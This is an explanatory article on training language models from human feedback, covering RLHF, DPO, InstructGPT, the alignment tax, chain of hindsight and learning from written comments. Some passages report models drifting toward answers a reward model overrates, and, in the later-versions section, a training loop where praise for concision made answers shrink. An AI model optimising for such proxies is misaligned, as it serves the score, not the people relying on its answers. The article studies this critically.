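# Training language models on language feedback and preference data, and what it does to their general abilities

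## What does it mean to train a language model on human judgements?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one by training it to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web, one small piece at a time. The result, called a base model, continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers usually train it further on what people think of its answers. This further training can use example answers that people wrote, choices between two answers, or written comments, and it produces an aligned model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. People like an aligned model's answers far better than a base model's. But the further training may also make the model worse at some things, because it moves the model away from the task that gave it most of its abilities.

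### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is zero if that probability was 1 and large if it was close to 0. The average penalty over a text is the cross-entropy, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce this average.

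Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, which puts it on a more readable scale. If a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. If only the third probability changes, to 1/1000, perplexity rises to 20. Because a single very unlikely token can raise perplexity this much, a model that has grown very sure of one way of phrasing things scores badly on text by people who phrase them differently.

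A language model can predict text well without behaving the way we want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example that a base model asked "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" That is a sensible prediction if the text comes from a web page of quiz questions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a more awkward case. If half of all people believe some misconception, a faithful model of human text will assert it about half the time. We want the model to represent the misconception without repeating it, and improving its predictions will not achieve that.

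### Three kinds of judgement

Suppose a model answers the prompt "Why do we have leap years?" with "A leap year has 366 days, with the extra day on 29 February." A person can respond to this answer in different ways.

- With a demonstration, the person writes a good answer from scratch: "The Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to go round the Sun, so we add a day every four years or so to keep the calendar in step with the seasons."
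- With a choice, the person sees a second answer next to the first, "Without an extra day now and then, the calendar would drift away from the seasons", and picks the second.
- With a comment, the person writes: "This tells me what a leap year is, but I asked why we have them. Mention the extra quarter of a day in the Earth's orbit."

A demonstration gives the model a complete answer to imitate, but somebody has to be able to write it. Choices are often easier to collect, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, since a person can recognise a good summary or poem without being able to write one. But a choice carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer. In a comment, a person can explain what was wrong and how to fix it, but training needs a numerical signal, which a comment doesn't directly provide. There is a standard procedure for getting that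 signal from demonstrations and choices.

### Fine-tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning

The procedure has three stages, and Lambert treats the version that OpenAI published in 2022 as the canonical one.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token training on demonstrations alone, with the same cross-entropy loss. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. After this stage the model reliably answers when someone asks it something. But SFT trains the model to reproduce one particular text, token by token, and can't show it which answers to avoid.

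Next comes the reward model. Developers take the fine-tuned model, remove the final layer that outputs token probabilities, and fit a layer that outputs a single number r(x,y), the score of answer y to prompt x. They train it on pairs in which a judge preferred answer y_w to answer y_l. To get from scores to choices they borrow a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. On that model, the probability that the judge prefers y_w is σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss for the pair is

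−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

This loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the judge's actual choice. If the two answers score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that judges all measure quality on the same scale, with some noise. This assumption is convenient but fits badly where people want different things from an answer.

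In the last stage the model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Left unchecked, it drifts towards whatever answers the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, and the full objective is to maximise

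E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (normally the SFT model), and E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π gives more probability to answers that are improbable under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty π could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

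### The best possible answer to that objective

The objective has an exact solution, which researchers had derived before anyone used it for the purpose described below. Of all possible distributions over answers, the one that maximises reward minus penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the probability that the reference model gives to an answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale. A made-up case with only three possible answers shows what β does.

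| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 13% | 34% | 66% |

A high β keeps the model close to the reference model, while a low β shifts probability towards C, which receives all of it as β approaches zero. The objective therefore narrows the output somewhat even when the optimiser works perfectly. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however good it is, and two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds. All this describes the ideal endpoint, and a real run, with limited data and steps, gets only part of the way there.

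Nobody can compute the optimum directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible sequence of tokens. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They took logarithms and solved the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term now stands alone, and it depends on the prompt only. The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Put what remains into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of π*, and the result is the DPO loss:

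−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the probabilities that models assign to existing texts, so it needs a fixed set of preference pairs but no separate reward model or newly generated samples. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

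With β set to 0.1, fitting a preference probability of 0.88 with DPO requires a gap of 20 between the two answers' log-ratios. That gap changes the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of about 485 million, but if each answer is 100 tokens long, it averages only about 0.1 in log-probability per token. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided that the probability of the rejected answer falls faster. DPO therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting even the answers that people chose.

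In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF using PPO (proximal policy optimisation) at its best setting. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption the two methods have the same optimum, but they may not produce the same results in practice. Lambert, who helped to build several early DPO models, thinks reinforcement learning has kept winning out despite its cost, but says the reason is hard to identify.

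### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the classic example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, the reward model's set had 33,000 prompts with rankings, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and more than 96% of the data was in English.

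For the rankings, a contractor put between 4 and 9 answers to one prompt in order, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The pairs from one prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they trained it on all the pairs from a prompt together.

The human preferences used here are a noisy training target. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and most comparisons had a label from only one person because of cost. Reward models trained on some contractors' labels predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

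The released recipe also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt full of examples, so a good prompt recovers part of the gain. Contractors even preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

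The test prompts behind the 85% figure came from people already using an instruction-following model, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The remaining limitation is that all the judges followed OpenAI's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow the preferences of a particular group of mostly English-speaking contractors and of the researchers who briefed them, and they do not claim that these are the right people to follow.

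Before any reinforcement learning, the SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, judged by the usual measure of prediction loss on held-out data. The team trained them for 16 passes anyway, because further training improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings, even as prediction got worse.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model together used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining had used. Because so little training changes a model so much, some researchers think the changes are superficial. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that alignment merely teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert agrees that a base model has much ability that its format hides, but he rejects the rest. He points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems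 can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to explain as a change of format. The dispute also affects whether an ability that seems to be lost after alignment can be recovered with the right prompt. It should be recoverable if alignment mostly selects a style, but may really be gone if alignment changes more than that.

Training recipes have also grown a good deal since 2022. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, used about a million fine-tuning examples, most of them written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For some 2026 models, developers also train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. With so many stages, it is harder to tell whether the preference data in particular caused the loss of an ability.

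### The alignment tax

Such losses are called the alignment tax, which is measured by comparing a model's other abilities before and after alignment training. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, defines it more formally in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the unaligned model performs at level Z on some capability and the aligned model performs at a lower level Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability. There can therefore be a tax on translation and none on arithmetic, and the tax is negative where alignment training improves a score. Leike also suggests measuring the tax in computing power. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is 100%.

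The term "alignment tax" entered the technical literature on language models with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The Anthropic team gave models of various sizes a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and compared test scores with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores fell slightly at every size. The experiment involved no RLHF, and the researchers warned that heavier interventions might well lower scores more. Trivial changes in the formatting of the Lambada questions moved the scores much further than the prompt did, which is a reason to be wary of any small alignment tax measured on a single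 benchmark. The InstructGPT paper applied the term to RLHF, because the first versions of the model lost some performance on several public tests.

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with the idea of an alignment tax, and Paul Christiano, who is also an InstructGPT author, with spreading the term. In that older usage, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* still follows, the tax includes anything extra needed to build an aligned system, such as developers' time and computing power, as well as any loss in performance, whereas here it means only the loss in performance.

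A model's performance can get worse in several ways, and each needs its own test. Perplexity on ordinary text measures how well the model predicts text. In the earlier example of a web page of quiz questions, "What is the capital of France?" is followed by another question, but an aligned model puts nearly all its probability on an answer. Its perplexity on that page has therefore gone up, though it has lost no knowledge of France. Meanwhile, its performance on tasks with right answers, such as reading comprehension or programming, may stay the same or may fall for other reasons.

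Variety is how much a model's answers differ when it responds to the same prompt many times. A model can lose variety even if every answer is good, and a benchmark that takes one answer per question can't detect the loss.

Accuracy is how often a model's statements are true, and calibration is how closely its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. One can improve while the other gets worse. For example, a model that goes from 60% right and 60% confident to 70% right and 95% confident has become more accurate but much less calibrated. Next-token training pulls the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies, because any other probabilities give a higher average loss. The pairwise loss has no term that does this, and a judge who cannot check the facts may well pick the answer that sounds more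 confident.

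## How does chain of hindsight train a model on rated answers?

Chain of hindsight puts a person's choice between two answers into words. The developer joins both answers into a single text, with a phrase such as "a bad answer is" or "a good answer is" before each, and trains the model on that text with the ordinary next-token loss. This requires no reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF and DPO instead use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choice into a number for training. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, reported that people preferred the resulting model to one trained with RLHF. They released the first version of the paper in February 2023, a few months before DPO appeared.

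### Building the training text

The rated answers come from an existing preference dataset. At each training step, Liu and colleagues drew a small batch of them, picked a template at random and filled it in. The model receives the filled-in template as one continuous text. Here is one of their templates with the leap-year answers from earlier.

| Piece of the text | What it is | Does it carry loss? |
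|---|---|---|
| Why do we have leap years? | Prompt | No |
| A bad answer is | Feedback phrase | No |
| A leap year has 366 days, with the extra day on 29 February. | Rejected answer | Depends on the reading (see below) |
| A good answer is | Feedback phrase | No |
| Without an extra day now and then, the calendar would drift away from the seasons. | Preferred answer | Yes |

Liu and colleagues describe the loss in two slightly inconsistent ways. They apply it to every model-generated token when they define the masking, which covers both answers, but average it over only the last answer when they describe training. Neither version applies the loss to the feedback phrases, because training on them hinders generation later. A model that had learned to predict those phrases might well finish an answer and continue with "A good answer is".

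Some of the templates put the good answer first ("A good summary: …, a worse summary: …"), so on either reading the model gets some training in writing bad answers. This is deliberate, because the model should learn to write well after a positive phrase and badly after a negative one. When using the trained model, the developer puts only a positive phrase, such as "Good", after the question, and the model writes from there.

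Training differs slightly from use, where no bad answer comes before the good one as it does in the table. The closest match in training is a text that puts the good answer first, but if only the last answer counts toward the loss, that good answer isn't counted.

The two dialogues in a preference pair are often very similar, so a model could predict most of the second by copying the first and learn little about the task. Liu and colleagues therefore hid a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens from the model during training. This hides up to ten tokens in a 200-token answer, and a model that only copies has to guess them.

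Liu and colleagues also added a loss on ordinary pretraining text from the Pile, a large public collection, to preserve the model's general language ability. They did the same for all their baselines, and the InstructGPT team had earlier done something similar. The method's main drawback is that it makes training texts longer. A text with two answers is about twice as long as a text with one, so it takes more compute to train on, and longer chains of rated answers would take even more.

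### Conditional fine-tuning and unlikelihood training

Conditional fine-tuning is a simpler version of the same idea. Each training text contains one answer, preceded by a control token that marks it as good or bad. When the model is used, the developer supplies the good token. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 method for reinforcement learning, works similarly. The model learns to predict actions given the total reward that followed them, and the developer specifies a high reward when using it.

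We can say exactly what this kind of training aims at. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, derived it for feedback of any kind, and the case of a single "good" label is the easiest to follow. Suppose that the answers come from a reference model π_ref, and that judges call answer y to prompt x good with probability p(good|x,y). A model that has learned the data perfectly will then give each answer this probability after the good token:

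π(y|x, good) = π_ref(y|x) · p(good|x,y) / p(good|x)

This is Bayes' rule, and it is also the optimum of the RLHF objective when the reward is log p(good|x,y) and β = 1. So although chain of hindsight uses no reinforcement learning, its ideal result is one that RLHF could also reach.

In the earlier made-up case, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If judges call them good 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, their probabilities after the good token become 20%, 50% and 30%. A loses most of its share, but C is still less likely than B, even though judges like it far more, because conditioning on "good" produces a typical good answer and C was rare to start with. The developer can go further by sampling new answers with the good token, having judges label them and training again. In the ideal case, a second round gives 4%, 46% and 50%, the same result as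 halving β.

Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone has the same target as conditional fine-tuning. So if conditional fine-tuning does better, it must be because the bad answers help the model learn more from limited data. Chain of hindsight gives the model even more to learn from, because it sees two answers to the same question together and can learn how they differ.

Unlikelihood training uses bad answers more directly. It adds a loss, usually −log(1 − p), that grows with the probability p the model gives to each token of a bad answer. The loss is 0.11 for a token with probability 0.1 and 2.30 for one with probability 0.9. The penalty is therefore largest on the most probable tokens, many of which are almost inevitable given the grammar or topic and are also common in good answers. The loss lowers the probability of every word in a bad summary, even though only a few of them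 make it bad.

The word "hindsight" comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a block to one place and the block ends up somewhere else. In hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method, the developer relabels the attempt as a successful try at reaching the second place, so the failure becomes useful training data. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* applies this to language models. If an output doesn't fit the instruction, an algorithm rewrites the instruction to fit the output, and the model trains on the new pair. On 12 BigBench reasoning tasks, the method matched or beat supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues regard it as chain of hindsight with only one answer in the chain, but with more complicated training because it combines three losses.

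### What the labellers preferred

Liu and colleagues trained two open base models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and OPT, on three preference datasets together. WebGPT contains 19,578 comparisons between answers to questions. Anthropic's dataset, usually called HH, contains dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third dataset contains choices between two summaries of a text.

In the main test, 75 hired English-speaking labellers compared an output from chain of hindsight with one from a baseline and picked the better one or declared a tie. They judged summaries of Reddit posts on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows percentages averaged over these criteria.

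| Opponent | Summaries: won / lost / tied | Dialogue: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.5 / 19.9 / 22.6 | 49.5 / 15.2 / 35.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.0 / 28.2 / 27.9 | 39.4 / 19.1 / 41.5 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3 / 29.6 / 28.2 | 36.8 / 22.1 / 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning with unlikelihood | 61.7 / 21.4 / 17.0 | 56.0 / 13.9 / 30.0 |
| RLHF (using PPO) | 45.3 / 30.8 / 24.0 | 36.9 / 23.4 / 39.8 |

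Leaving out ties, chain of hindsight beat the RLHF baseline about 60% of the time on both summarization and dialogue. Its lead was smaller on the accuracy of summaries (38.7% to 31.8%) than on their coverage (49.2% to 28.9%), and smaller on helpfulness in dialogue (7.6 points) than on harmlessness (19.4 points).

Chain of hindsight beat the model trained with unlikelihood loss by a wider margin than it beat the base model. Liu and colleagues concluded that this loss damages a model's ability to generate text. Conditional fine-tuning did slightly better than plain supervised fine-tuning on both tasks, so training on bad answers seems to help when they are labeled as bad.

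The dialogue test was somewhat artificial. Having people chat with every model would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues took existing conversations and replaced the assistant's replies with new ones. The people in these conversations were therefore responding to replies that the tested model had not written. This doesn't obviously favour one method over another, but the test can't measure how a model copes when something it wrote makes a conversation go wrong.

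The smallest models did slightly worse with chain of hindsight than with supervised fine-tuning, and the advantage appeared only as the models grew. This is possibly because small models have trouble connecting the phrase in front of an answer with the differences between two long answers. The largest models tested are small by current standards, so we don't know whether the trend continues.

### Does the wording matter?

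In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used only language from templates, which they filled in according to the ratings, although they present the method as learning from language, which should carry more information than a rating. A phrase such as "a good answer is" only shows the model which answer won, which is the same one bit of information that DPO uses. Liu and colleagues say that one could use open-ended comments from people, but they chose not to in this study. Such comments can identify what is wrong with an answer, as in "Misses the ethical concerns", an example from *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation.

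To test whether the wording helps, the paper compares the full method with a version that used only bare good and bad labels. On summaries, labellers preferred the version with language 15.1% of the time and the version without it 10.6% of the time, with ties in the remaining 74.3%. Those figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 14.1% and 11.6%. Both pairs add up to 25.7%, so either fits the number of ties, but the advantage is 4.5 points in the table and 2.5 in the text.

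The gap is small whether it is 4.5 points or 2.5. With so many ties, it would take about 480 independent comparisons to distinguish a 4.5-point gap from zero at the usual 5% level, and nearly 1,600 for a 2.5-point gap. The version without language also beat the RLHF baseline, by 42.4% to 32.1%, so most of the method's advantage remains without the phrases.

The experiment compared two ways of stating the same rating, so a small difference is about what we should expect. It didn't test whether a model learns more from comments describing what was wrong, so I would not read this as evidence that language feedback is useless.

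### How strong was the RLHF baseline?

The main comparison, in which chain of hindsight beats RLHF, is informative only if the RLHF model was trained well. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues point out in *Back to Basics* that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train it, takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. Liu and colleagues say they tuned both PPO and the reward model for the best possible results, and RLHF came second to chain of hindsight on their automatic measures.

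RLHF looks weaker when judged by the labellers' choices. On summaries, chain of hindsight led RLHF by 14.5 points, plain supervised fine-tuning by 15.8 and conditional fine-tuning by 12.7. RLHF therefore looks only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning, a much simpler method, and worse than conditional fine-tuning. On dialogue, chain of hindsight led RLHF by 13.5 points, supervised fine-tuning by 20.3 and conditional fine-tuning by 14.7, so RLHF looks the best of the three. These comparisons are indirect, because they rely on each method's results against chain of hindsight, but they suggest that the RLHF model has only a modest advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

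Other teams have had better results with PPO on the same dialogue data. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (2024), a model trained with PPO and an improved reward model beat a supervised fine-tuned model by 78% to 22%, while a model trained with DPO won by 66% to 34%. An RLHF model as strong as the PPO one might well have beaten chain of hindsight.

But the same data can make reward training look slightly harmful or very useful, depending on the starting model, so a weak result for reinforcement learning needn't mean that it was run badly. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares several objectives on the HH data with two model families, Qwen and Gemma, measuring each trained model against the original instruction-tuned one. For Qwen, fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the decided comparisons, and fine-tuning followed by direct training on a reward won 73.8%. For Gemma,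 the figures were 50.1% and 75.9%. Liu and colleagues' result shows that chain of hindsight beat their own PPO runs on models of modest size, but I don't think it supports the more general claim that the method beats RLHF. They also didn't compare it with DPO, which soon became the obvious alternative for anyone who wanted to avoid reinforcement learning.

### Later versions

Chain of hindsight did not become a standard stage of training. The Tülu 3 recipe of 2024, for instance, has no similar stage. But researchers continued to train models on answers together with their feedback, and later replaced the templates with real comments. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces this approach through ALT, a 2024 method that keeps the feedback in the training text, to the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues.

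Luo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, answer mathematics problems. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then commented on the answers as a reviewer would. The researchers put each comment before the matching question and trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the answer the comment was about. When using the trained model, they supplied a very positive comment and had the model write an answer to match.

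The model learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it got 68.5% right with a wholly positive comment in front and 17.1% with a wholly negative one, compared with 63.8% for the base model. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the positive comment. This is good evidence that a model can train on bad answers without making its good ones worse, an assumption behind Liu and colleagues' templates.

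A single round of this training achieved little, though. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on correct answers alone reached 30.4%. Further rounds, in which the model wrote new answers conditioned on positive comments and GPT-5-nano commented on those answers, raised the average to 38.7%. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, reached 38.4%. This fits the three-answer example, where a second round moved the model much further towards the best answer. Luo and colleagues likewise think that repeated interaction is the essential part of reinforcement learning and that the numerical reward is dispensable.

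GRPO was trained on GPT-5-nano's scores, although a program can check most mathematics answers exactly, and exact checks might have made it stronger. Luo and colleagues' method also made some use of numbers. They used the correctness of answers to choose one right and one wrong answer to each question for the first round, and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as positive.

The comments also made the answers shrink over successive rounds. Positive comments often praised an answer for being concise, so the model wrote shorter answers, which earned more praise for concision. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to stop this. A reward model that overrates short answers could cause the same problem, so replacing scores with comments doesn't remove the danger of optimising for the wrong thing.

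Their results are more informative about the effect of language than the templates could be. Casual comments in the style of an ordinary user ("That looks right to me") gave an average of 32.8%, and detailed ones in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%, with otherwise identical settings. Better comments seem to produce a better model, at least on one model and one kind of task. The natural comparison would be a bare good-or-bad label on the same answers.

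*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes between treating feedback as a goal and treating it as part of the model's situation. In chain of hindsight and its descendants, feedback is a goal, since the developer supplies the praise first and the model writes an answer to match it. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model instead writes a draft, receives a comment on it, and writes a second version with the comment in view. Training teaches the model to do as well without the comment.

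## How does a model learn from written comments on its drafts?

In imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), a person comments on a model's draft, a model rewrites the draft to fit the comment, and developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten draft. The fine-tuned model then works without comments. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with 100 comments, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 5,000.

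### What a comment adds to a choice

A written comment can carry far more information than a choice between two answers, which carries a single bit. A comment drawn from a thousand equally likely ones carries about ten bits, though some of that information may not be useful.

Annotators in the 2023 study also took about three times as long to comment on a summary of a Reddit post (182.5 seconds on average) as to choose between two summaries (61.5 seconds). Writing a summary from scratch took 195.5 seconds, only slightly longer than commenting, so comments save little labour on short summaries. They should save more on tasks that are hard to do but easy to criticise.

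Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the parts of a comment help a model correct an answer. They took good answers to difficult user questions, many of them about programming or mathematics, and had a model plant one error in each. In one example, the error makes a database command delete all accounts instead of only inactive ones. A second model then revised the answer, with or without a comment. The table gives the share of revisions that fixed the error.

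| What the revising model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A comment that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A comment on what is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| A comment on how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only that something was wrong added about 10 points, while giving it the full repair added 32. The first kind of comment is the closest here to a one-bit judgement. Gemini 3 Flash gained less because it found most of the errors without help. All these comments were correct and addressed a single fault, which we can't expect of comments from real users.

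### One Reddit post, from draft to training example

In a post from the 2022 study, a woman wonders whether to ask her boyfriend if he once lied to her. An InstructGPT model drafted a one-sentence summary about whether she should ask "her committed boyfriend if he lied about visiting an old flame".

One of the researchers then commented that the summary should drop the word "committed", which the post doesn't stress. The researcher said it should add that the visit would have happened about four months into the relationship, that the boyfriend denied it when they were both drunk, and that he has lied before. It should also explain that she is torn because asking might bring her peace, but she has already raised the matter once.

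Next, the model received the post, the draft and the comment, and wrote 20 refinements. The researchers selected one automatically. The selected refinement placed the visit early in the relationship, included the denial and the earlier lies, and dropped the word "committed". It left out the four months and the reason for her hesitation. When the model revised the same draft without a comment, it kept "committed" and added little except that she was torn.

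Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the post followed by the selected refinement. This training text leaves out the draft and the comment, so the model learns to produce refinements from the post alone, which previously required a comment. Chain of hindsight, by contrast, keeps both the bad answer and the feedback in the text. The loop can then repeat with new comments on the fine-tuned model's drafts.

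The 2022 team converted the comment and the refinements into vectors and selected the refinement whose vector was most similar to the comment's. This works if a comment describes the ideal text, as the one above does. It works less well for a comment such as "too vague", and it did no better than picking at random with the more varied comments of 2023. The 2023 team instead asked a model whether each refinement incorporated the comment, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

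### Why train on the best refinement?

Scheurer and colleagues derive the procedure from an explicit goal. Given a reward R(x,y) for answer y to prompt x, they want the model to match the distribution

p*(y|x) ∝ exp(β · R(x,y))

Here β multiplies the reward, whereas in the RLHF formula it divides it, so a large β now means a stronger preference for high reward. To bring the model π close to p*, they minimise KL(p* ‖ π). Since p* stays fixed during training, this is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy

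−Σ p*(y|x) · log π(y|x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the ordinary SFT loss on answers drawn from p*, but nobody can draw from p* directly.

Importance sampling avoids this problem. The developer draws answers from another distribution q and multiplies the loss on each by p*(y|x)/q(y|x), which corrects for answers that q produces more or less often than p* would. With only a few samples, the correction is reliable only if q resembles p*. The distribution of refinements is a sensible choice for q, because the comments bring refinements closer to what people want.

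The weight still contains q(y|x), which would have to be computed by summing over every draft and comment that could have led to that refinement. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that q is the same for all the refinements they sampled. Each weight is then exp(βR) divided by the sum of exp(βR) over the prompt's sampled refinements. If three refinements have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their weights are 39%, 35% and 26% at β = 1, and 72%, 27% and 1% at β = 10. The researchers let β go to infinity, which gives the best refinement all the weight, and the loss becomes −log π(y_best|x).

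The assumption about q is hard to believe, since any model writes some refinements far more often than others. Without the division by q, the common ones remain overrepresented. At a finite β, the model would fit q(y|x) · exp(βR(x,y)), rescaled to add up to 1. This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the refinement procedure in place of the reference model. An alternative derivation in the paper's appendix, which treats ILF as Bayesian inference, gives a distribution of this kind directly.

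As β goes to infinity, p* puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, which is what reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would aim for. This also weakens Scheurer and colleagues' claim that ILF preserves variety because it fits a whole distribution of good outputs, while reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward.

Some variety remains because the sampling is limited. For each post, the 2023 team chose the best of only five refinements of one draft, and a different draft or comment would have led to a different choice. The model therefore learns a distribution of chosen refinements, which narrows if the developer samples more refinements per post. The experiments measured the quality of the summaries, not their variety, so this claim is untested.

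### Results on 5,000 summaries

ILF fails if the model that writes the refinements can't act on a comment. Scheurer and colleagues first tested this ability by giving models sentences with up to ten insults and telling them which ones to remove, up to a maximum of three. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly. GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time with 175 billion parameters, 8.2% with 6.7 billion and 1.2% at the smallest size. The team used only the largest models from then on.

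For the main experiment, 31 annotators chose between two summaries of each post, commented on the worst fault of a third summary, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. About 77% of the comments were about missing content and 16% were about accuracy. FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, generated the drafts and the refinements.

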